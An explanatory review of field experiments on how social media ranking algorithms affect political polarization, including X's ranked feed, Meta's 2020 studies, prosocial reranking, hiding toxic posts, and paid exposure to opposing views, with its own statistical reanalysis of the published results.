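The feeds differed in ways that could produce such a shift. The ranked feed had a smaller share of posts from news organizations than the chronological feed (11.3% versus 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%), but only a slightly larger share of liberal ones (33.0% versus 32.0%). These differences could arise without deliberate political bias. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political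 positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted the posts that drew engagement, which in that setting happened to be conservative.

### Do the two effects really differ?

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not by themselves establish that the effects differ, especially when the groups are of such different sizes. The difference needs its own test. If the algorithm's influence were fully reversible, switching it off should have moved opinions by −0.124 SD. The estimate was +0.017, which is 0.141 away. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.043 for switching on and 0.023 for switching off. The two groups contain different people, so the standard error of the gap is

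√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

The gap is 2.9 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry.

Random assignment doesn't explain the asymmetry, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people's original feeds. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were, among other differences, more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's demographic profile, and the asymmetry remained. They also predicted each person's original feed from that person's characteristics. The effect did not vary significantly with the predicted feed, but it did with the feed people had actually used. Both checks cover only traits that the researchers measured. People who switch away from a ranked feed may, for example, want more control over what they read, and may react differently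 when they lose it.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. Because the standard error was 0.043, only an estimate larger than about 0.085 SD could have been significant, so if the true effect is smaller than that, any significant estimate would exaggerate it. Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the shift, but the researchers warn that the sample is too small to compare subgroups reliably.

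### How an algorithm's influence could outlast it

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's ranked feed includes posts from accounts that users don't follow, and users start following some of those accounts because they like the posts. When they later turn the algorithm off, they still see posts from those accounts in the chronological feed.

To check this, the researchers looked at which accounts 2,387 consenting participants followed, 556 of whom had started on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative accounts (by 0.17 SD) and more conservative activists (by 0.18 SD), with no significant change for liberal accounts. Switching it off changed neither. After the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts that participants' chronological feeds would have contained was 9.0 percentage points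 higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5), or 60% higher, for people who had used the ranked feed. This estimate is less certain than the survey results because it comes from the minority who installed a browser extension.

The experiment shows that the algorithm changed both whom people followed and what they thought, but not that one change caused the other. It also didn't turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people to see whether their opinions stayed changed. The claim that the effects persist is based on comparing people newly exposed to the algorithm with long-term users. A stronger test would randomly assign new users to a feed when they join, then switch half of them to the other feed months later.

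Much of this may also not apply to Facebook in 2020. González-Bailón and colleagues explain that the feed then showed only advertisements and posts from a user's friends, followed Pages and groups. Reshares could still introduce someone to a new source, but the ranking had far fewer opportunities to do so than X's had in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues offer the account-following mechanism as a reason for Meta's null results, but it was probably weaker on Facebook than on X. They point out that people who deactivated Facebook in 2020, and so also lost their followed accounts, reported fewer net votes for Trump. This fits their explanation, but the effect did not meet its preregistered threshold for significance.

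Feeds have since become more like the one on X. González-Bailón and Lazer note that Facebook has added content chosen purely by algorithm since 2020. When the first papers appeared, 32 months after the experiments, the political scientist Kevin Munger complained that TikTok had already upended the kind of social media they studied. He calls this a problem of temporal validity, meaning that a correct finding about a platform can stop being true. The X experiment's findings could become outdated too, but *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's ranked feed still amplified right-leaning content, by 23.3% relative to the chronological feed, and had no significant effect on the amount of left-leaning content.

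### Small doses, short experiments and volunteers

The experiment that reduced untrustworthy sources is the clearest example of a small intervention, removing only two or three posts a day from a typical Facebook feed. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, points out in an article for the university that Meta's emergency measures had already cleaned up the control group's feed, so the experiment had less to remove.

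Rizoiu adds that Meta's fact-checkers, whose verdicts determined which sources counted as untrustworthy, published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software extended such verdicts to about 180 million matching posts during the year, but much misinformation still went unflagged. One estimate put the total impact of unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines at 46 times that of flagged content. These gaps weaken any claim about misinformation in general, but they are less damaging to the experiment itself, because the researchers showed users less of everything those sources posted, including falsehoods that no fact-checker had examined.

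The null result among heavily exposed participants answers the small-dose objection better, but those estimates are less precise. Among the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, untrustworthy sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from Pages and groups. If the nearly 16,000 participants resembled Facebook users in general, only about 400 were in that top 2.5%. With 200 people in each group, a simple comparison would have a confidence interval of about ±0.2 SD, so it could miss an effect larger than any the project found on attitudes. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would narrow the interval somewhat. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues conclude only that such changes to the feed are unlikely to have immediate effects.

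Three months is a short time to undo loyalties held for decades, and Wagner thinks an election campaign is probably the least likely time to find a fall in polarization. In Hendrix's interview, Wagner says an ideal study would have started two Januaries before the election, treating some people early and others late. But the opportunity came only in the spring of 2020, and the researchers had to rush to design the studies and obtain ethical approval. The short duration is a better explanation for the null results on partisanship than for those on more changeable opinions, since seven weeks was long enough to shift some opinions of that kind on X.

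All of these experiments also relied on volunteers. Weighting the Meta samples to match Facebook's users corrects for traits the researchers measured, but the one person in 75 who agreed to let a company alter their feed may differ from other users in ways they didn't measure. Gauthier and colleagues recruited from a paid survey panel and accepted only people who used X at least several times a month, so they expect smaller effects among occasional users. Because each experiment changed the feeds of a tiny fraction of users, none could show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and politicians and publishers adapted to it.

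### "Independence by permission"

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence. Wagner, who watched the project for more than 500 hours and interviewed 41 people, wrote that Meta gave them "independence by permission", and concluded that the results were trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for future collaborations.

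The academics never held the raw data on individual users, but they could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One team asked for data on who followed whom and was refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible and that another team was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. The episode looks more important since the X experiment, where the accounts people followed were the leading explanation for the algorithm's influence.

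Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments before the other papers, and they had told Wagner they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects. The academics agreed, and the order has an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyze. But it meant that the public's first impression of the 17-paper project came from the papers most likely to show no effect.

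The most serious restriction for this question was on what the academics could test. According to Wagner, some wanted to invent changes to the platform, but Meta would not let them propose anything that required new engineering. So they could not build a ranking system designed to reduce hostility and compare it with the existing one.

### What can a null result from switching off support?

The full experiment by Gauthier and colleagues makes it hard to defend the conclusion that X's algorithm had no influence on its users' opinions, but many readers would have drawn that conclusion from the half that resembles Meta's. In that half, they switched the algorithm off for 1,841 people and found a change of 0.017 SD in political opinions, with an interval from about −0.03 to +0.06. If they had run only that half, they could reasonably have reported a precise null result.

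The Meta results are still useful to a legislator considering a law that requires chronological feeds. They are good evidence that imposing such a feed on existing users will not noticeably reduce hostility between the parties within a few months, and that it may increase the share of untrustworthy content, though probably by less than 68.8% in ordinary times. They provide very little evidence about people who have not yet joined a platform or about feeds full of strangers' posts, and no evidence against a ranking system built to reduce hostility.

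## Can reranking a feed reduce hostility, and what does it cost?

Academics have since built and tested such ranking systems without any platform's help. In two field experiments, changing which political posts people saw made them less hostile towards the other party, by about one or two degrees on the 100-degree thermometer. Several experiments of this kind have also had unwanted effects, including one few would have predicted.

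### How a browser extension reranks a feed

Both experiments used browser extensions to intercept people's feeds. The extensions sent each batch of posts to the researchers' server, where a language model or a simpler text classifier scored each post. The server returned the posts in a new order, and the page displayed them as if the platform had sent them in that order.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Their software picked out the political posts, and a language model then checked each one for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

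Scoring posts added about three seconds when a feed first opened. The control group had the same delay, so it cannot explain any difference between the groups. A more serious limitation is that the extension can only rearrange posts the platform has already sent. It can move a hostile post far down the page, but to show someone extra hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds.

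### A week with fewer hostile posts, or more

The 1,256 people who completed the study were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Each person took part in one of two parallel experiments, which had separate control groups. After three days with an unaltered feed, the treatment group in one experiment had hostile posts moved down for a week, and the treatment group in the other had hostile posts added.

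People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Each result is only just significant, but they come from separate groups of people and both are in the predicted direction. Combining the two tests gives a p-value of about 0.003, so chance is unlikely to explain the two results together.

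The size of the effect is harder to estimate because the two treatments changed exposure to hostile posts by very different amounts. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. One treatment removed about 15 of these and the other added about four. If each hostile post reduced warmth by the same amount, the first treatment should have had nearly four times the effect of the second, but the two effects were about equal. Adding a hostile post may matter more than removing one, or the estimates may be too noisy to show the difference.

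Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys inside the feed. On a 100-point scale, people shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, and people shown more hostile posts reported similar increases. These differences did not appear in the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

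The paper reports no significant change in engagement and suggests that any effect would be small, but the figures don't support that much confidence. People reshared 0.46% of posts when hostile posts were ranked lower, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A 38% fall in resharing would matter to a platform, but an experiment of this size could not distinguish it from chance.

### Five rankers on three platforms

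Stray and colleagues ran a larger and much longer test, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They invited other researchers to propose ranking systems, and a panel of academics judged the entries. Three winning systems and two chosen by the organizers ran on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The team randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to one of the five systems or to the platforms' usual ranking.

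Two of the rankers only reordered posts and comments. They used software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that rates text for "bridging" qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other three inserted new posts. Challenging Stereotypes, for example, looked for posts in which people or places didn't fit their political stereotype, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.

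The effects on polarization and experience in this table are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization | User experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved bridging posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults, outrage and fearmongering down | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
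| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of the feed with politically surprising posts | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model predicted both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five pooled | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

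All five rankers had negative estimated effects on polarization. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account of the results, takes this as a sign that a variety of algorithms might work. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five rankers were compared with the same control group, as in the 2020 feed experiments, and a chance shift in that group could make every ranker look good. The experiment also can't establish which ranker is best, because the gap between Add News and Diverse Approval, which had the largest and smallest estimated reductions, is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

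Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree fall in the thermometer gap with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. The 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. In the Challenge, only about half of the narrowing came from people warming to the other party, and the rest came from people cooling towards their own. The comparable effect in the Challenge was probably under one degree. The 1.5-degree estimate is also not quite significant (p ≈ 0.06). The full index, which also includes questions about how comfortable people would be having friends in each party, did show a significant effect.

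An effect this small does not contradict the null results from Facebook and Instagram in 2020, since most of those experiments could not have detected it. The Challenge team thinks the results differ because the algorithms were different. Meta's partners tested changes such as chronological feeds and fewer reshares, rather than posts chosen to bridge divides. Both explanations could be right, and only a direct comparison on the same users could tell them apart.

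Exposure was also low. Participants averaged only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms with the extension running, while half of them reported more than 90 minutes of total social media use a day. Most of that time was presumably on phones, where the extension didn't work. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of these rankers for everyone. They also argue that an algorithm can keep working as long as it runs, whereas one-off treatments, which narrow the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, may wear off.

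### How far can the polarization result be trusted?

Chance is unlikely to explain all three significant results, but it could explain some of them. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The published estimates imply p-values of about 0.02 for polarization and 0.002 for user experience, so the evidence that the rankers made people's experience worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced hostility. Still, the polarization result is more credible than its p-value alone suggests, because reducing polarization was the main purpose of four of the five rankers and Piccardi and colleagues had already found an effect in the same direction.

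The researchers also disclosed several departures from their plan. They merged two planned outcomes into the index of user experience. A software fault had corrupted their counts of posts seen on Facebook, so they replaced the planned engagement rate with a raw count of likes, shares and similar actions. Their preregistration did not specify exactly how to build the polarization index, though they used a standard method.

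Many participants dropped out. Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey, 9,386 kept the extension for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey in January 2025. The plan had allowed for as many as 12,000. Just over half of the main sample answered at least one of the two later surveys.

People left the treatment and control groups at almost the same rate, so the comparison is probably fair. But the heavy losses make the result less precise and affect whom it describes. It applies to people willing to keep a research program in their browser for months, and 62% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

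Much of the effect may also have come from X. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the estimate fell to −0.015 SD and was no longer significant. But when they excluded only people who had used it for more than five minutes a week, the estimate stayed at −0.027. The first exclusion left just over half of the survey responses, so the smaller estimate could be due to chance.

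### What the rankers cost

The measure of user experience is based on whether people said that, on each platform in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. The pooled fall of 0.038 SD came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. This side effect is slightly larger than the pooled reduction in polarization.

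Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news lowers people's mood, that posts contradicting their beliefs are unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. Displacement alone is an unlikely explanation, because Diverse Approval also replaced political posts, with hardly any effect on experience, and Add News removed nothing. The content of the new posts and the lack of testing are more plausible explanations. The Challenge team acknowledges that its rankers never went through a proper cycle of user testing, as a commercial product normally would.

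Add News also failed in its main aim, which was to increase people's knowledge of the news. The estimated effect was −0.089 SD, with an interval from about −0.22 to +0.04, so any gain was small at best. It had the largest estimated effect on polarization, though that was not its main purpose. Across all five rankers, Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on news knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence, but they did find a small rise in general trust in other people, a secondary outcome.

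Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 on Reddit (about 11%), but rose by 0.32 on X (about 11%). Total time across the three fell by about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that a ranking can be better for society without being worse for business.

That conclusion is reasonable for the average, but the rise in time on X did not hold for every ranker, and Diverse Approval clearly reduced it. The five rankers' separate estimates for X average about +0.13 minutes, while the two bridging rankers together give +0.32, exactly the published pooled figure. This is probably because the statistical model compares people who started treatment on the same date. It gave the control group start dates that match the two bridging rankers, which launched in September, while the other three mostly started in October. The pooled figure therefore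 largely describes two of the five rankers.

### Hiding toxic posts altogether

An earlier experiment found a clearer downside for platforms. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and hid toxic posts and comments from a random group of them for six weeks. Their extension hid any text that software predicted more than 30% of human readers would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. This removed about 7% of what users would have seen and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

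People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9% drop, and saw 27% fewer ads there. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that hid toxic posts could therefore lose revenue while some of its users saw such posts elsewhere.

People may have used the cleaner feed less without liking it less. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. People seem to engage with toxic posts out of curiosity, even when they would rather not have seen them.

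Hiding toxic posts also reduced the average toxicity of participants' own posts and comments, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This reduction is a likely source of interference, and it supports the view of Stray and colleagues that changing everyone's feed would do more than changing the feeds of scattered volunteers.

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping team then tested whether a less toxic feed improves mental health. They hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, which cut toxic material from 7.75% of what people saw to almost nothing. Symptoms of anxiety and depression, measured with standard questionnaires, rose by 0.15 SD (p = 0.003), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. If a platform hides toxic posts to protect its users' mental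 health, this is a reverse effect in the strict sense.

Half of the control group had posts hidden at random, at about the same rate as in the treatment group, and their symptoms did not get worse, so a general dislike of interference with the feed does not explain the harm. The researchers think the treatment group got worse because people lost a sense of contact with others. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users. Much of the hidden political content came from the participant's own side, so the filter may have removed arguments participants agreed with as well as insults from opponents.

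There are reasons to wait for a replication before accepting an effect of this size. The analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though dropout was similar in both groups. The loneliness result comes from only one of the two waves of participants. The effect of 0.15 SD is also more than twice the improvement in mood that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook entirely, even though this intervention removed less than a tenth of what people saw on their computers.

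The Challenge provides a partial check. Its ranker that moved toxic posts down changed well-being by +0.003 SD, with an interval of about ±0.05. But that ranker also promoted friendlier posts and left the toxic ones in the feed for anyone who scrolled far enough, and the questionnaire measured good mood rather than symptoms. Both results can be right if people are better off with toxic posts further down than with none at all. Nobody has yet tested the two treatments side by side.

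### Ranking by what people say they want

If clicks and viewing time are poor guides to what people value, a platform could ask people instead. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this idea without changing anyone's feed. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the top ten in the user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They asked the users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

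Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed, and left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD). People liked the ranked feed's tweets slightly more overall, but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18 SD). In Twitter's internal tests, people had stayed on the site longer with the ranked feed, so it seems that political posts they did not want were holding their attention.

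Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. Readers did not feel significantly better about the other party after reading these tweets than after reading the ranked feed.

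The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's software had already picked for engagement. A platform could search a far larger pool and might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. Still, the result shows a conflict between two aims that designers often treat as one, because giving people the political posts they ask for can make a feed more pleasant while reducing their contact with the other side. Two interventions in the Challenge, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, had the opposite problem. They added material meant to help, and people's experience got worse.

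### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-known claim that a well-meant ranking change backfired is about Facebook in 2018, and it does not come from a published randomized experiment. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported Zuckerberg's January announcement that the News Feed would prioritize what friends and family shared. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions".

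Facebook also had a commercial motive. People had been liking, commenting and resharing less during 2017, and the company wanted to reverse the decline, according to internal documents described by CNN Business reporter Rachel Metz. The new measure gave points for each kind of interaction and took account of how close the people involved were. Emoji reactions, including the angry face, counted five times as much as a like (Nieman Lab, 2021).

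By that measure the change had some success. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that interactions began to recover. But employees warned internally that the change was making Facebook an angrier place. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) reports that company researchers found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage because such posts drew comments and reactions. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's head, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing well while articles on self-care and animals struggled. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which revealed the documents, noted that BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience and so had an interest in the outcome.

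Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That is a fair answer to the charge that the change created those divisions, but a weaker one to the narrower charge, reported by the company's own researchers, that the new ranking rewarded angry posts. The researchers' evidence is also limited. Everyone's feed changed at about the same time, in a midterm election year, so comparing posts from before and after cannot isolate the effect of the ranking.

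The proposed mechanism is plausible, because a comment earns points whether it is friendly or angry. A 2026 study of X, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, describes a similar pattern. Democrats often reply to posts that conflict with their values, and the algorithm may treat those replies as interest and show them more such posts. The researchers caution that nobody has yet tested this explanation with an experiment.

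Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers adapt to a ranking system, but that in 2018 they adapted to what earned points rather than to what the points were meant to encourage. Rewarding constructive writing therefore might not lead publishers and politicians to write more constructively. An experiment on a few thousand users would have missed how publishers adapted.

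## Does exposure to opposing views harden opinions?

The best-known field experiment found that exposure to opposing views hardened opinions, at least among Republicans, but most later experiments did not find this effect. Designers who mix both parties' posts into a feed hope that people will dislike their opponents less after hearing from them. Sceptics expect people to look for reasons to reject unwelcome messages, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and to become more attached to their existing views.

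### A month of retweets from the other side

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random subset of each party $11 to follow a Twitter bot for a month, without saying what it would post. Each day the bot retweeted 24 messages from the other side, using a list of 4,176 accounts that included politicians, opinion leaders, media organizations and nonprofit groups. To keep people reading, the researchers paid up to $18 more for weekly quizzes about the tweets. They also had the bot post a picture of an animal twice a day, deleted the pictures just before each quiz, and asked people to identify the animal.

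The researchers had preregistered two opposing predictions, one that contact with the other side would reduce polarization and one that it would backfire. They also predicted that any backfire would be more likely among conservatives. Their outcome was the average answer to ten policy questions, on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, so it measured opinions on issues rather than feelings about the other party.

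Republicans who received the offer ended the month 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who did not (p = 0.008, interval about 0.03 to 0.21). That is about 0.11 SD, similar to the shift Gauthier and colleagues found when they switched on X's ranked feed. If the aim was to bring the parties closer together, the Republican shift is a reverse effect in the strict sense. Democrats' shift of 0.02 points in the liberal direction was not significant (p = 0.45).

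Bail and colleagues conclude that the backfire differed significantly between the parties, but that difference needs its own test, as it did in the X experiment. The effect was 0.12 points for Republicans and 0.02 for Democrats, a gap of 0.10. The published figures imply standard errors of about 0.045 and 0.026, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.05. The gap is roughly 1.9 times its standard error, which is borderline. The experiment is fairly good evidence that Republicans' opinions hardened, but weak evidence that Democrats react differently.

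### Where the figure of 0.60 comes from

Accounts of this experiment often quote a much larger effect of 0.60 points. That is the estimate for the 53 "fully compliant" Republicans, who answered every quiz question about the tweets correctly.

The 0.60 is a complier effect. Bail and colleagues calculated this effect under three definitions of taking the treatment, each met by fewer people than the last. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect of 0.12 by the share of people who met each definition gives results close to theirs. The last column gives each published estimate divided by its standard error.

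| What Republicans did | Number | Share of those offered the bot | 0.12 ÷ share | Published estimate | Estimate ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the offer | 316 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Followed the bot all month | 181 | 57% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 2.73 |
| Answered some quiz questions correctly | 121 | 38% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.73 |
| Answered all of them correctly | 53 | 17% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 2.53 |

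The paper notes that the effect increases with compliance, but most of the increase comes from dividing the same 0.12 by a smaller and smaller share of participants. The increase is therefore weak evidence that people who read more of the tweets hardened more. The last column barely changes because all four rows rest on the same comparison between the same two groups. The Democrats' estimates grow in size in the same way, from −0.02 to −0.14, but are never close to significant.

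The calculation also assumes that the offer affected only the people counted as treated. That is reasonable if the treated group is everyone who followed the bot, but not if it is only the 53. Another 121 Republicans answered some of the questions correctly, so they had evidently seen some of the tweets. The estimate of 0.60 is therefore calculated as if only the 53 changed, when those 121 probably did too. Even if the assumption held, the interval would run from about 0.14 to 1.06.

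### What else could have moved Republicans?

Bail and colleagues could not identify why Republicans became more conservative. Their additional analyses made them confident that people were not simply reacting to being studied, and that the liberal bot's messages were not more extreme than the conservative bot's in a way that explained the result. They could not exclude several other explanations:

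- The bot gave people more political content of any kind, and that alone may have strengthened their views.
- The liberal bot retweeted more women and members of racial and ethnic minorities, and some Republicans may have reacted to the messengers instead of the message.
- The bots retweeted prominent figures, who are more polarized than ordinary voters. Republicans may have been reacting against elites in particular.

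The experiment may also have tested a kind of exposure that rarely happens, because many participants might have ignored the tweets if they hadn't been paid.

### Subscriptions to the other side's news

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested a gentler form of exposure on Facebook and found less hostility towards the other party but no change in political opinions. At the end of a survey, 37,494 Facebook users were randomly divided into three groups (Levy, 2020 working paper). One group saw buttons to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*. Another saw buttons for conservative outlets, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, and the third saw no offer. Nobody was paid to subscribe. Of the people offered outlets from the other side, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets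 from their own side.

Many then read what they had subscribed to. Among people who let Levy record their browsing, offering opposing outlets increased visits to those outlets' websites by 79% over two weeks, from 1.7 to about 3. They also shared more of the outlets' posts, including without adding a comment, so they were not sharing them only to mock them.

About two months later, 17,635 people answered questions on twenty political topics, such as new tariffs and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The opinions of people offered liberal outlets and people offered conservative outlets differed by 0.005 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval excluded any effect larger than 0.8% of the gap between liberals and conservatives. An average near zero could hide some people being persuaded while others hardened their views,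 so Levy compared people of different ideologies and found no evidence of a backlash.

Offering people news outlets from the opposing side slightly reduced hostility. They scored 0.03 SD lower on an index of affective polarization than people offered outlets from their own side, and the estimate for those who subscribed was 0.06 SD. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between ratings of the two parties narrowed by 0.58 degrees, or 0.96 for subscribers.

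These figures compare opposing news with more news from a person's own side, not with an ordinary feed. Levy chose that comparison because people who received no offer were more likely to complete the final survey (48% against 45%), which could bias any comparison with them. Most of the difference seems to come from the opposing news, but Levy could not rule out an effect of zero under worst-case assumptions about dropout.

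Levy suggests that feelings changed when opinions did not because people learned some of the other side's arguments and understood its positions better without finding the arguments convincing. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results. The largest change was in how difficult people said it was to see things from each party's point of view. Levy found no strong effect on their knowledge, and no sign that they had come to see the other party as less extreme.

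Levy also estimated that the gap would narrow by 3.94 degrees if Facebook showed everyone equal shares of news from both sides, but by only 0.25 to 0.62 degrees if the feed were as balanced as the rest of people's news reading. The larger estimate assumes that people would keep using a feed they had not chosen. Nyhan and colleagues later cut like-minded content on Facebook by about a third and found no significant change in attitudes, though their result is uncertain enough to be consistent with an effect as small as the one Levy measured.

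### Changing the default news source

During the 2018 midterm election campaign, Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021, *The consequences of online partisan media*) gave participants in a panel of 1,037 people an incentive to change their browser's default settings and the social media accounts they followed. The changes were meant to show them more news from either Fox News or HuffPost, a left-leaning site. Records of about 19 million web visits showed that the change in their news consumption lasted at least eight weeks.

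The change had little direct effect on political beliefs and activities, according to the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust* (2021). The main consequence was a side effect, a loss of trust in the mainstream press. The result counts against a large backlash, but the sample was too small to settle whether opinions changed slightly. Even with only two equal groups, a simple comparison would have an interval of about 0.12 SD either side of the estimate, which is four times the size of Levy's effect on hostility.

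### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

The most intensive of these experiments paid committed partisans to watch hours of the other side's television. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) used viewing data from internet-connected televisions to find regular Fox News viewers. They explain in an interview with Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they first asked people which prime-time hours they would be willing to spend watching CNN. They then randomly assigned the willing households to receive either $15 an hour for watching or nothing. They used quizzes about the programmes to check that people had watched, and the paid group answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

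The paid group had 304 people and the control group 459, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes the participants as overwhelmingly strong conservatives who watched about 14 hours of Fox's prime-time programming a week. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week from 31 August to 25 September 2020.

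Their views moved towards CNN's reporting. Three days after the payments ended, they were less likely than the control group to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and more likely to support voting by mail. They rated Donald Trump about 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer. They also became 0.20 SD more doubtful that Fox would discuss something bad Trump had done.

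Viewers' attitudes to policing, climate change and race were largely unchanged, and Picot reports no effect on how people voted. Viewers also didn't come to trust Joe Biden or like CNN more. Broockman and Kalla think some opinions changed because viewers learned things that Fox had left out, such as how much higher COVID infection rates were in America than in other countries. Two months later, most viewers had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions.

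The researchers could afford only one treatment group, and they chose Fox viewers because a Republican was president. The experiment therefore can't show how CNN viewers would respond to a month of watching Fox.

### Why did the Twitter experiment come out differently?

| Experiment | What people saw | Why they saw it | Opinions | Feelings and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 retweets a day from the other side | Payment and weekly quizzes | Republicans 0.11 SD more conservative, no significant change among Democrats | None reported |
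| Levy | Posts from up to four news outlets | Free choice | No significant change | Hostility 0.03 SD lower than with own-side news |
| Guess, Barberá and colleagues | More Fox News or HuffPost | An incentive to change settings, then free choice | Little change | Less trust in the mainstream press |
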